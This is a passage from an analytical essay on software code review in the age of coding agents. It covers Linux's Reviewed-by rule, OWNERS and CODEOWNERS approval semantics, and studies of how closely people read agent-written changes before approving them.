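In the first version of a written rule, Kozlowski argued that making a statement requires "some sort of conscious mind". In the second, he argued instead that tools cannot take responsibility for a review. That is a better basis for the rule because it doesn't depend on what AI systems are or how many bugs they find. Ryabitsev's practical complaint supports it: if the address in a Reviewed-by doesn't lead to a developer, later questions about the code go unanswered. David Hildenbrand (2026) suggested the words "with known identity", noting that the kernel already required a known identity for sign-offs.

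Corbet applied the patch on 25 May, and it was among the documentation changes submitted for Linux 7.2. A Reviewed-by must now come from someone who "has done the work and is a person with known identity".

The patch didn't change the rules for Acked-by or Tested-by, and neither tag has an explicit rule against tools. But their definitions refer to a person, and Hildenbrand assumed that acks come from real people. Babka also noted that developers customarily don't add "Tested-by: kernel test robot" to every patch that the robot tests without finding a bug.

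The rule also doesn't stop a person from using Sashiko for much of her review. Babka supported reserving the tag for people "whether they use a tool or not to help them". A developer who reads a clean report from Sashiko, skims the patch and sends her own Reviewed-by meets the requirement to be a person with a known identity. As in 2007, it is up to her to judge whether she has "done the work".

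## What does an owner's approval commit the owner to?

A Linux maintainer who accepts a patch usually keeps maintaining that part of the kernel. The owners listed in a project's OWNERS or CODEOWNERS file have a similar role. These files specify whose approval a change needs, but not what an owner commits to by approving it.

### How an ownership gate finds the owner

Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, keeps files named OWNERS in its directories. Each file lists people qualified to review changes to that directory and everything below it. Chromium's *Code Reviews* requires a positive review from an owner of every directory that a change touches. Owners of a parent directory can also give that review, though Chromium advises authors to choose the owners listed closest to the changed code, who are likely to know it better.

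The "set noparent" keyword stops this inheritance, so owners from higher directories no longer count as owners. If someone uses it without listing new owners, nobody can give owner approval for the affected files, according to Gerrit's *find-owners*. The "per-file" keyword limits a rule to files whose names match a pattern.

GitHub's *Introducing code owners* (2017) announced a different design, in which one CODEOWNERS file covers the whole repository. Each line contains a file pattern and one or more owners, and the last line that matches a file determines who owns it. GitHub automatically asks those owners to review changes to the file. Their approval, like other approvals on GitHub, is optional unless an administrator requires it. When a line lists several owners, approval from any one of them is enough, according to GitHub's *About code owners*.

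Suppose the shop in the payment retry example uses OWNERS files. The top-level file lists the chief engineer, the one in payments/ lists the payments lead, and the one in shared/ lists the platform lead. The folder shared/http/ has no file of its own, so the platform lead owns it too. The agent's change touches payments/ and shared/http/, so it needs approval from both leads, or from the chief engineer alone, who owns everything. If the payments file contained "set noparent", the chief engineer could still approve the edits to shared/http/ but not those to payments/.

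A CODEOWNERS file with the same people might look like this:

```
*            @chief-engineer
/payments/   @payments-lead
/shared/     @platform-lead
```

Here the chief engineer's approval doesn't count for either folder, because a later line matches each of them. If somebody moved the first line to the bottom, it would override the other two, and only the chief engineer's approval would count.

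In the original example, the payments owner's approval was enough to allow the merge. That fits a CODEOWNERS file with a line for payments/ and none for shared/http/. Nobody who looks after the shop's network code had to see the change. This kind of gap can also be accidental, since GitHub skips any line with invalid syntax and assigns no owner if the person named lacks permission to edit the repository.

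### What owners judge

At Google, a peer's LGTM covers correctness. An owner then considers whether the code will be easy to maintain, whether it adds to her technical debt (future work created by shortcuts), and whether her team has the expertise to maintain it. Google says she can do this without focusing on the details of each line, after quickly checking that the main reviewer did a proper job.

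Kubernetes also asks its approvers to look at the change as a whole and consider how it interacts with other features, whether it stays compatible with older and newer versions, and how it defines the interfaces and settings that users will rely on.

Chromium's guidance covers who should be an owner in more detail than what an owner should check. An owner should have been a member with full commit access for at least three months, have made a substantial number of non-trivial changes to the directory, have written or reviewed substantial work there in the last ninety days, and have time to review promptly. Another version of Chromium's *Code Reviews* calls these "guidelines more than they are hard rules". If an owner is overloaded or someone else knows the code better, Chromium suggests that someone else review the details before the owner gives a high-level review.

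Kubernetes developers found in 2018 that they disagreed about what an owner's approval meant. The bot treated an owner's /lgtm as an /approve too, so an owner who only meant that a change looked fine could merge it by accident. Crickenberger (2018), in *Allow /lgtm to not also mean /approve*, proposed separating the two. Clayton Coleman replied, "I will approve things that I have not looked at except cursorily", but ruled out ever giving an /lgtm to something that didn't deserve approval. Tim Hockin took /lgtm to mean a detailed review, and /approve to mean that the approver had authority over at least part of the change and was satisfied with it, or with the people who had reviewed it.

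People gave more definitions of /approve that September, when Srinivas (2018) raised the matter again in *Decouple /lgtm and /approve (important especially for top level approvers)*. Quinton Hoole used it to confirm that the right people had reviewed a change adequately, even if Hoole hadn't reviewed it. Daniel Smith used it to confirm that the goal suited the project and the high-level structure was sound. Brendan Burns thought it implied an /lgtm. Josh Berkus pointed out that some teams used /approve to mean "merge it", while others used /lgtm for that.

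Few people could approve changes to certain files, such as those listing the outside software that Kubernetes uses, so large changes often needed Hockin's approval because of one small part. Hockin wanted to approve only named files, without giving "tacit approval to things I didn't really process sufficiently".

They also disagreed about whether an approval should remain valid after new edits. Unlike an /lgtm, an /approve stayed when new code was added. Smith wanted it to be permanent, while Hockin thought new code should probably cancel it. Burns worried that authors would then have to ask owners for approval again every time they updated a change to match the shared code. Under the existing rule, an owner could approve early and never see the version that was merged. Most of these developers treated /approve as a judgment about direction or about other people's reviews, so it is poor evidence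 that the owner read or understood the code.

### Refusing, maintaining and being on call

When people say that an owner "takes ownership" of a change by approving it, they may mean that she had the authority to refuse it, that she must now maintain it, or that she is on call to respond when it fails. The written rules mostly cover the authority to refuse.

An owner's authority to refuse a change is limited. If a directory has several owners, one can usually approve a change that another would have turned down. Google also tells owners to be open to outsiders' changes that improve the codebase.

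An owner's duty to maintain the code is largely a matter of custom. GitHub describes code owners as people "responsible for code in a repository", and Kubernetes says its OWNERS files "designate responsibility", but neither says what owners must do after a merge. Google comes closer, since its questions only make sense if the owner's team will have to maintain the code. Chromium's written duties concern reviewing, so an owner who approved a change and then refused to repair it would break none of them. Some teams have a "you land it, you own it" rule, which puts the duty on whoever merges the change.

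None of these four sets of rules puts owners on call. When a change breaks something at Google, the teams that depend on the code usually roll it back. In Chromium, "sheriffs" can revert a change without waiting for its owners. A company may well put owners on its on-call rota, but then the duty comes from the rota and applies equally to code they never approved.

| Review rules | Authority to refuse | Duty to maintain | On call |
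|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Written | Implied by the questions owners ask | Not stated; affected teams usually roll back |
| Chromium | Written | Not stated; owners must keep reviewing | Not stated; sheriffs can revert |
| Kubernetes | Written | "Responsibility", without details | Not stated |
| GitHub | Only if the repository requires owner approval | "Responsible", without details | Not stated |

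### When an owner's approval means less

An owner sometimes approves a change just by submitting it, as at Google. Gerrit has a setting for this, which applies to whoever uploaded the latest version. Kubernetes leaves implicit approval off by default, but lets owners type /approve on their own changes as long as someone else gives the /lgtm. Self-approval is reasonable for handwritten code, because an owner who writes a change for her own directory has presumably decided that it belongs there. It is less safe when she submits an agent's work. If the directing developer had owned payments/, her ownership could have met the approval requirement before anyone asked whether the retry code belonged there.

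Projects can also make everyone an owner by putting an asterisk in place of an email address in an OWNERS file. According to Gerrit's *find-owners Backend*, this effectively exempts the file's directory from owner approval, because whoever uploads a change is then an owner and approves it implicitly. Many OWNERS files in Fuchsia, a Google operating system, contain the asterisk.

In a CODEOWNERS file, an asterisk matches every file, so the owners listed after it own the whole repository by default. Lulla, Kula and Treude (2025), in *Automated Code Review Assignments*, studied 645 popular repositories with valid CODEOWNERS files. The asterisk appeared in 64% of the files and was the only rule in 244 of them. In those 244 projects, readers can't infer from an owner's approval that she knows a particular part of the code, because the same owners cover all of it.

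GitHub also accepts a team as an owner, and then any member can approve, including one who has just joined. Kubernetes lists the members of such groups in its own file because outsiders can't audit changes to GitHub's teams.

Naming owners doesn't ensure that they take part. In the 222 repositories that Lulla and colleagues examined more closely, an owner reviewed, approved or merged 19% of all pull requests. Many of the remaining pull requests changed no owned file, and the researchers didn't know which repositories required owner approval. But even when a pull request changed an owned file, an owner merged it only about a fifth of the time.

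Some changes bypass the local owners. Renaming a function that hundreds of directories use could take weeks if every owner had to approve it, so Chromium lets certain people set an "Owners-Override" on mechanical changes. At Google, some reviewers can approve low-risk automated changes anywhere in the codebase. Google may ask local engineers about riskier changes, but they can't veto the process that produces them. The local team still has to maintain the result, even though it had no authority to refuse it.

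Owners may also lose their status after approving a change. Chromium regularly removes inactive owners, and a co-owner can start the removal of an owner who has failed to meet expectations for more than a quarter. Kubernetes moves approvers with fewer than ten recorded contributions in a year to an "emeritus" list, whose members can advise but not approve. This keeps the owner lists useful, but the person who approved the payment retry might no longer be an owner when the customer reports the double charge, and her successors may never have seen the code.

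### Does ownership reduce defects?

Research on this question mostly measures who wrote the code, rather than who could approve changes to it. *Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011) found that ownership was related to failures in Windows Vista and Windows 7, before and after release. It measured a developer's ownership of a component as that developer's share of the component's commits, or recorded edits. Components with many minor contributors were more likely to have defects. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) also found a relationship in the Eclipse programming tool and the Firefox browser, but its strength varied.

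Later results were mixed. In *Code Ownership in Open-Source Software*, Foucault, Falleri and Blanc found a significant correlation between ownership and faults in, at best, fewer than half of the seven open-source Java projects they studied. A module's size had much more influence on its faults. In *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015) found the relationship in four Microsoft products, where files with no strong owner had on average six times as many bugs as files with a strong owner.

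This doesn't show that weak ownership caused the bugs. Bad design may both add bugs to a file and force several teams to edit it, and engineers told Greiler and colleagues that design problems were one reason for weak ownership. The engineers worried about files that several people were unexpectedly changing, but not about files they had chosen to share.

Software quality seems to be related to who reviews the code as well as who writes it. *Revisiting Code Ownership and its Relationship with Software Quality* (Thongtanunam, McIntosh and colleagues, 2016) studied six releases of two large open-source systems, Qt and OpenStack. Between 67% and 86% of a module's contributors had only reviewed its changes. Modules were more likely to have defects after release when a larger share of their contributors had done little writing and little reviewing. Modules without such defects tended to have many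 contributors who wrote little but reviewed a lot.

These studies give some reason to have people around who know the code. They don't show that requiring an owner's approval achieves this, because the listed owners are often not the main authors. Lulla and colleagues found that 79% of the individuals named in CODEOWNERS files were outside their repository's 100 most frequent committers.

### When no colleague wrote the code

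When a person wrote the code, an owner who hadn't written it could usually ask them about it. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that after an agent's session ends, there is no colleague to question. The owner can still refuse the agent's next change, since that authority never depended on who wrote the code. But Google's question about whether the team has the expertise to maintain the code is harder to answer.

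The agent might do the maintenance instead. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) looked for later fixes to changes that agents had made in popular GitHub projects, mostly in the first half of 2025. The same agent opened 69.6% of the fixes and humans opened 27.4%. Fixes within 30 days were rare, but agents' changes had 1.62 times the odds of needing one compared with human changes in the same projects (3.7% against 2.3%). Agents have improved a great deal since then, so the gap may be smaller now.

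Even if agents can do most repairs, somebody on the team has to notice the fault and judge whether the repair is right. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues note that when a human developer abandons code, an experienced colleague usually adopts it. That colleague gained her experience while the original author was still active. If an agent both writes and fixes the code, nobody on the team gains that experience.

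The signs that someone knows the code are also less reliable. Chromium requires an owner to submit substantial changes, which used to be good evidence that she knew the directory, but she can now meet the requirement with agents' changes that she barely read. Researchers have the same problem because they commonly estimate ownership by counting commits or lines. *Code Ownership* (Thongtanunam and Tantithamthavorn, 2024) compares these two methods. OpenAI's agent Codex commits under the developer's own GitHub account, and Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found a marker of its involvement on fewer than 2% of those commits, so a developer who delegates everything to Codex could look like a very strong owner by either count.

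She could make up some of the lost knowledge by reviewing carefully. In *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), a study of 33 students who built software with agents, those who read more of the agent's code felt more strongly that it was theirs. The correlation was moderate (0.43), and half the students had read 30% of the code or less before committing it. The study didn't test whether students who felt the code was theirs could also repair it.

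An owner can keep part of her promise without understanding the code. If the payment retry fails in its first week, the payments lead can revert it and refund the customers. That option doesn't last. At Google, for example, developers start to depend on new code very quickly, and a rollback sometimes breaks their work. Once other parts of the shop rely on the retry, the payments team has to repair it in place, and to do that someone has to work out what the idempotency key is for.

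## How closely do people read changes before approving them?

An approver's claim to have read a change is hard to check because reading leaves almost no trace. A review platform stores comments, verdicts and times, but not where the reviewer looked. Researchers have to infer reading from those records, so most of their findings are about how much reviewers write and how soon they approve.

### Review before coding agents

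Code review once made sure that people looked at every line. In the inspections that Michael Fagan formalised in 1976, developers went through the code together in long meetings. These were slow and hard to schedule, and many organisations moved to the lighter review that is now normal, in which each reviewer looks at a change alone at a convenient time.

Bacchelli and Bird compared what people at Microsoft wanted from this lighter review with what they got in their 2013 study, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*. They watched 17 employees review code, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and classified 570 review comments. Finding defects was the top reason for reviewing among 44% of the programmers and the same share of the managers. Yet only 14% of the comments were about defects, mostly small logic errors. Another 29% suggested improvements to code that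 already worked, such as removing unused lines.

The interviews suggest that few comments were about defects partly because reviewers did not always look closely, though the code may also have had few defects. Some employees complained that reviewers concentrated on formatting mistakes because those are easy to find, and others admitted that they only looked for obvious bugs in code outside their own area. Interviewees said their main difficulty was understanding the change. In the survey, 91% of programmers said that unfamiliar files took them longer to review, and 82% said that reviewers who knew the files gave different, mostly deeper feedback. A colleague who had never worked on payments could have read all 240 lines of the payment retry and commented only on a variable name.

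Bacchelli and Bird analyzed comments only from discussions with at least two comments. That part of their study shows what reviewers wrote about, but it leaves out reviewers who approved without commenting, so it can't show how often that happened.

Reviews in those years were also quick. For three large Microsoft products and two open-source projects led by Google, the median review took between 15 and 21 hours, much of it probably waiting, and had two reviewers and three or four comments. Reviews inside Google were even faster. *Modern Code Review*, a 2018 study of the company, drew on 12 interviews, a survey with 44 respondents and the logs of nine million reviewed changes. The median change had about 24 lines and went through review in under four hours, and fewer than a quarter of changes had more than one reviewer.

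A reviewer who quickly approves 24 lines may still have read them carefully, since a person can study that much code in a few minutes. The payment retry change is ten times as long. Google's reviewers could follow a rule of looking at every line partly because their colleagues sent them such small changes.

Light review still seems to have been better than none. McIntosh, Kamei and colleagues studied three open-source projects, Qt, VTK and ITK, in *The Impact of Code Review Coverage and Code Review Participation* (2014). They looked at coverage, the share of changes that were reviewed, and participation, how involved reviewers were. They estimated that components with low coverage had up to two more defects after release, and those with low participation had up to five more. A longer version, *An Empirical Study of the Impact of Modern Code Review Practices* (2015), found that reviewers'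 expertise was also linked to quality. These are correlations, and a rushed team may both write worse code and review it less. But they give some reason to care whether a reviewer engaged with a change, not only whether she approved it.

### Does a person review the change at all?

In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 GitHub pull requests written by coding agents. They used AIDev, a dataset that identifies pull requests opened by agents, and included only repositories with at least 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. Of these pull requests, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had comments only from automated reviewers, and people visibly took part in the remaining 16%.

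Duma and colleagues counted every change without comments as unreviewed, so their figure of 61% for agents' changes includes any that a colleague read and approved without commenting. They also didn't separate merged changes from rejected ones, and a maintainer who closes an unwanted pull request may have no reason to review it. The 61% is therefore not the share of agents' changes that were merged without anyone looking at them.

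The result also depends heavily on the project. Some repositories in the data had both agent-written and human-written changes, which allows a fairer comparison.

| Changes in the same repositories | Agent-written (9,616) | Human-written (5,574) |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded review | 29% | 35% |
| Some human participation | 30% | 31% |
| *Of the changes with a review:* | | |
| Only people reviewed | 8% | 25% |
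| Only automated reviewers | 58% | 53% |
| Both | 34% | 22% |

In these repositories, agents' changes went without a review slightly less often than people's changes. In the repositories outside the comparison, about 74% of agents' changes had no recorded review, which raises the overall figure to 61%. The 61% therefore reflects the projects where agents were working more than how reviewers treat an agent's code.

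People took part in reviews about equally often whether a person or an agent wrote the change, but they were much less likely to be the only reviewers when an agent wrote it. It's unclear how this affects reading, because a reviewer may skim code if an automated reviewer has already gone through it, or may follow the automated reviewer's comments to lines she would otherwise have passed over. Duma and colleagues didn't control for the size or difficulty of the changes, so agents and people may have been doing different kinds of work.

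*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) gives more recent numbers, but only for merged changes. The paper mainly proposes a way to test whether developers understand AI-written work, and it measures review to show why this is needed. It covers 2,135 open-source repositories that belong to 224 organisations working on AI, and compares the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. A change counts as reviewed if someone other than its author submitted a review within eight weeks, including approvals without comments.

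In June 2026, people had reviewed 71% of the merged changes that carried traces of an AI coding tool and 79% of the others. The rate for the others had hardly changed from about 77% in early 2024. The eight-point gap was typical of the whole period, but it comes from counting every change equally, which gives the most weight to the repositories that merge the most changes. When Bodkin and colleagues instead weighted each repository by its number of regular contributors, the rate was 78% for both groups. The difference seems to come from projects that have few regular contributors but merge a great many AI-written changes.

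Human review was much rarer for 42 accounts that each merged at least 300 changes in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. Bodkin and colleagues defined the group by volume alone and didn't check how the accounts produced their code. Among repositories active in every quarter of the study, the June 2026 rate was 44%, so much of the fall comes from projects that entered the data later.

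None of these comparisons cleanly separates human code from AI code. Bodkin and colleagues found traces of AI tools in 17% of the changes that developers submitted in the second quarter of 2026. Like other counts of this kind, that figure is a minimum, so many of the "other" changes must also contain AI-written code.

The clearest evidence of a fall in human review comes from a single company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output, measured in merged changes per engineer, within twelve months. The firm gave the researchers its review history and records of AI use, which covered 802 developers and 196,212 changes between January 2024 and April 2026. By April 2026, the firm labelled about 90% of its changes as written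 by AI, and engineers had roughly met the target.

Over the period, the share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The number of changes had tripled since early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown by only 50%.

The median change had also grown from 35 lines to 61, so each reviewer would have had to read about three and a half times as many lines as before to cover every change. Reviewers are unlikely to have managed that alongside their other work.

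Some of the fall came from the firm's decision late in the period to send some changes through AI review and automatic approval, without anyone claiming to have read them.

The fall in human review doesn't seem to have been specific to AI-written code. He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that those labelled AI-written were just as likely to get a human review as the rest. As the number of changes rose, every author's work became less likely to get a human review, including the code people still wrote by hand.

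### What reviewers write when they take part

A person can appear in a review without reading much of the change, but her written comments give some indication of how closely she read it. At the firm with the output target, the share of changes that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that people approved without any comment stayed at around half of all changes, so it rose from a little over half to about 70% of the changes that people reviewed.

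The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while her silent approvals roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of time for detailed reviews and dealt with the extra work by approving it without comment. But silent approval was already the most common kind of human review at this firm before the target, when people still wrote most of the code. Even then, the firm's review history didn't support taking an approval to mean that a colleague had studied the change.

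When reviewers did engage with AI-written changes, they don't appear to have reviewed them less closely than other changes. After June 2025, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes by the same author in the same month, and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. He et al. treat both results as correlations because they couldn't see how the firm decided which changes to label.

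The share of changes that developers later reverted didn't rise. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that many faults don't lead to a revert. The revert rate is even weaker evidence of how closely people read changes, because code that nobody read may work well, and a revert only shows that somebody noticed a problem afterwards.

Reviewers in the open-source AI projects also left fewer comments per changed line. In early 2024, they wrote about 4 inline comments (comments attached to particular lines) for every thousand changed lines. In June 2026, they wrote 1.4 on changes with traces of AI and 1.8 on the others. Bodkin and colleagues say the decline suggests reviewers were paying less attention.

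In the same data, comments per change fell less than comments per thousand lines. Calculated from the published monthly totals, a reviewed change in early 2024 averaged about 370 lines and 1.45 inline comments. In June 2026, changes without traces of AI averaged about 600 lines and changes with them about 770, and both averaged about 1.1 comments. Most of the decline per thousand lines therefore comes from changes getting longer.

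How worrying this is depends on what the extra lines are. If they are ordinary code, reviewers are spreading a similar effort over much more of it. But the line counts also include generated files and copies of outside software, which Google's guide, for example, allows reviewers to scan over. One such file can add thousands of lines to a change without adding anything a careful reviewer would comment on.

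The content of comments has changed as well. In the repositories where Duma and colleagues could compare agents' changes with human-written ones, 26% of people's comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling an agent to fix a failing test, compared with under 2% on human-written changes. A reviewer who gives such an instruction may have worked out what is wrong from the code, or may have seen only that a test failed and never opened the file. The researchers classified the remaining comments, apart from those addressed to other automation, as human review, but this category includes "lgtm" and "thanks" as well as detailed criticism. They tried to separate the two kinds of comment and gave up because the boundary was too unstable.

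### Do reviewers look less closely with experience?

A reviewer who has approved fifty of an agent's changes without trouble might read the next one less carefully. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, looked for this effect in AIDev, the dataset that Duma and colleagues also used. They selected 400 people who had each reviewed agents' changes at least ten times (11,429 reviews in all) and compared the earlier half of each person's reviews with the later half.

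Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Between the first and last tenth of people's reviews, inline comments fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving, and the rest didn't change.

These percentages are shares of reviews, so they don't show how many changes the reviewers accepted in the end. If someone comments on a change twice and then approves it, that counts as one approval in three reviews. The approval rate would rise if agents needed fewer rounds of comments to get a change right.

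Yu and colleagues think the most likely explanation is habituation, meaning that reviewers inspect less after many good experiences. Their evidence is that reviewers whose approval rate had risen by more than ten points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those with a steady approval rate commented as much as before. They argue that reviewers who had merely learned that agents deserved more trust would have approved more often but kept inspecting as closely.

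This argument depends on comments being a measure of inspection, which they aren't. If the agents' code improved during those months, a reviewer who read every line as carefully as before would find less to object to, so she would write fewer comments and approve more often. Approvals also tend to need fewer comments than requests for changes, so comments would probably fall as approvals rose, whatever the cause. Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality, and they acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved.

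They checked some other explanations. Agents' changes weren't getting smaller, so reviewers didn't simply have less to read. Reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general either, because approvals of human-written changes in the same repositories fell from 37.8% of reviews in January 2025 to 29.1% in June. But both habituation and justified trust in agents would produce this difference between agent-written and human-written changes. It might also arise if developers gave agents their simpler tasks and kept the harder ones.

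Among people who had reviewed changes from several agents, approval rose by about nine or ten points each for GitHub's Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Cognition's Devin. All three agents received updates in 2025, so improvements in all of them could explain the increases, but an improvement in only one could not.

The best evidence for habituation is that approvals followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date. If better agents were the whole explanation, the date should have mattered more. The two are hard to separate, though, because a reviewer's experience grows as the months pass, and the median reviewer in the study had only 17 reviews to analyse. Experience can also improve the code itself, since some of these reviewers may have been assigning the agents' tasks and learning to describe them better.

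Some habituation seems likely, given how people behave with other routine checks, but this study can't show how much of the rise in approvals it explains. An experiment could test for habituation more directly by planting known faults in some changes and checking whether reviewers miss more of them as they gain experience. The data also end in July 2025. Agents write much better code now, so a similar rise today would be easier to justify.

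Justified trust in the agent does little to support a reviewer's claim to have read a change. If she skims because the agent has earned her confidence, she may be using her time sensibly, and her approval may be a good prediction that the code works, but she still hasn't read the change.

### Reading that leaves no trace

Counting comments can make reviewers look more careless than they are. Duma and colleagues say they had no empirical basis for telling a silent approval from no review at all. Reviewers also discuss changes away from the platform. Bacchelli and Bird found that reviewers at Microsoft went to talk to the author of the change in person 20% to 40% of the time. When an agent wrote the change, the reviewer can talk to the developer who directed it, and that conversation won't appear in the comments either.

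A comment can also make a review look more thorough than it was. A reviewer might comment on a name in the first file and never reach the last one, or post a problem that an AI tool found for her. Her comment shows only that she or her tool looked at one part of the change.

Waiting times are no better as a measure of reading. Yu and colleagues found that the median wait between a change being opened and a person reviewing it grew from 3.9 hours to 13.5 as reviewers gained experience. They think longer queues are a more likely explanation than more careful work. A platform records when the reviewer submitted her verdict, so a thirteen-hour gap might include an hour of reading or none.

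Timestamps can occasionally show that an approver didn't read a change. If she approves a 900-line change twenty seconds after an agent opens it, she hasn't read it. Once a change has been open for a while, a quick approval after the latest edit doesn't show this, since she may have read an earlier version and needed only a moment to check the edit. A long delay before approval never proves that she read anything.

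Some developers say they have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". One person's remark can't show how common this is, but it is more direct evidence about reading than any count of comments, because he is describing his own habits.

Within the same projects, people took part in reviewing agents' changes about as often as their colleagues' changes, so the evidence doesn't support the idea that they routinely approve agents' work unread while reading their colleagues' work with care. But each reviewer now has far more lines to read, and there is no sign that reviewers have found the time to read them all. An approval without comments is therefore weak evidence that anyone read an agent-written change from beginning to end, and it was never strong evidence for a handwritten one.

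If neither approver of the payment retry left a comment, the engineer investigating the double charge can't conclude that they were careless. In the open-source AI projects, around three quarters of merged changes had no inline comment from a human reviewer, even excluding the highest-volume accounts. She will have to ask the approvers what they read, though they may not remember.

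## Must an approver understand agent-written code before it is merged?

An approver could have read the whole payment retry and still missed the double charge if she didn't know what an idempotency key is for. Reading a change is useful mostly because it helps a person understand it. Developers now disagree about how much an approver has to understand when an agent wrote the code.

### Four degrees of understanding

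A person who says she understands a change may mean that she knows what it is for, how it works, how it can fail, or how to repair it without the agent's help. The table applies these degrees of understanding to the payment retry.

| Degree | What the person can do | Would it have exposed the double charge? |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Say what the change is for: trying a payment again when the connection drops | No, because the code does try again |
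| Workings | Trace the code: after a failure, it creates a key and sends the request once more | Only if she also knows what the payment service does with the key |
| Failures | Say what happens when something goes wrong, including when the shop never receives the confirmation of a charge | Yes |
| Repair | Make every attempt use the same key, and find the customers who have already paid twice | Yes, though she needs this skill only once somebody has found the fault |

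People don't always reach these degrees of understanding in order. The payments lead, who presumably knows how the payment service behaves, could have asked without opening a file whether every attempt used the same key. Exposing this fault took knowledge of both payments and the code.

### Why somebody should understand the code

Code that nobody understands is hard to fix when it breaks. In *AI writes code faster. Your job is still to prove it works* (2026), Addy Osmani asks how an on-call engineer could debug a change at 2 a.m. if the developer who submitted it can't explain why it works. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that coding agents have moved the main bottleneck from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it. Undo, which commissioned the survey, sells debugging tools, so it benefits from that conclusion.

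The on-call engineer can ask an agent to explain the code, and that may well be enough when a program crashes and leaves an error message. If the code is clear, she might not need help. So the debugging argument supports keeping code that somebody can understand when it breaks. It doesn't show that the approver has to understand it before the merge, especially since the approver may be asleep or have left the company when the code breaks.

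Review also spreads knowledge through a team. Chris Hughes, in *Pull Requests Were Never Really About the Code* (2026), recalls reading trusted colleagues' changes to learn from them, not to check their work. Hughes thinks a reviewer mainly needs to know what capability a change added and which assumptions shifted. Learning this is a good reason for colleagues to study a change, but they would learn as much by reading it a week after the merge. However, a reviewer who has already approved a change has little reason to go back to it.

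The best argument for understanding a change before the merge is that tests check only what somebody thought of. According to threedots.tech, a developer who reads only the tests has to hope that the agent missed no edge cases and covered every side effect. In *Why are good developers so wary of agentic development?* (2026), Rachel Laycock, chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, similarly says that experienced developers are cautious about agents because they know that building something isn't the same as having it work in production. The payment retry passed all its tests, but asking about a lost confirmation before the merge would have saved customers money, while asking three weeks later would have helped only with the refunds.

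### Does using AI weaken a developer's grasp of the code?

Reviewers used to be able to assume that the author, at least, understood a change. A randomised experiment in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) casts some doubt on that assumption. Its 52 participants were programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. Half could use a chat assistant, based on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, that could write the whole solution on request. The others had the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz about Trio without AI.

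Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports that the group with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The paper gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect was fairly large, at about three quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738, p = 0.01). The assistant saved people about two minutes on average, but this difference was not statistically significant.

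The gap was widest on questions about debugging and narrowest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without the assistant learned to debug by running into more errors (a median of three, compared with one for people who had it) and fixing them. The breakdown by question type was exploratory, so it deserves less weight than the overall result. If it is right, it matters for approvals because spotting a fault in somebody else's code is more like debugging than like following what the code does.

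Results also varied with how people used the assistant. Four participants had it write everything and averaged 39%. Two others had it write the code but then questioned it until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the participants chose their own way of working, so the two who questioned it may already have been better programmers.

The experiment is better evidence about developers who direct an agent than about approvers, since every participant was producing code. The quiz tested general knowledge of the library, not whether participants could explain the code they had just submitted. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to have a stronger effect than a chat assistant because agents require even less from the person. That seems likely, but they didn't test it.

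Other trials have had different results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a 211-person trial by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later test taken without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. The gains went mostly to people who had asked for explanations, while those who had used the assistant to generate text lost their gains once they had to work without it. A developer who works with AI may therefore understand a subject better than she otherwise would, but her colleagues can't tell from the finished code whether she does.

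### The case for not reading

On 23 July 2026, Robert C. Martin wrote that his current strategy was "to not read any of the code written by my agents". Martin's book *Clean Code* taught many programmers to write code for human readers. He said that not reading the agents' code was the only way to benefit from their productivity, and that he surrounded them with "extreme constraints" instead. These included several kinds of tests, quality metrics and mutation testing, in which a program makes small deliberate changes to the code and checks whether any test fails.

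The post divided programmers. *No-Look Coding and the Five Stages of Grief* (2026), by an engineer who started in 1981 and sided with Martin, describes one camp that insisted on reading every line and another that called reading code an anti-pattern. A few teams have made the second view their policy. A talk at AI Engineer World's Fair on why "software factories" fail quoted one of their rules, "Code must not be reviewed by humans".

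Martin hadn't given up reading altogether. In August he said he "barely" looked at the code, but he told developers to read an agent's audit of its own work very carefully, particularly the part about what it had not done. The constraints also slowed the work. Goldsmith (2026), in *Uncle Bob Stopped Reading the Code*, reports that Martin saw agents finish small tasks ten to twenty times faster than he could, but put his overall gain at about five times after all the checks.

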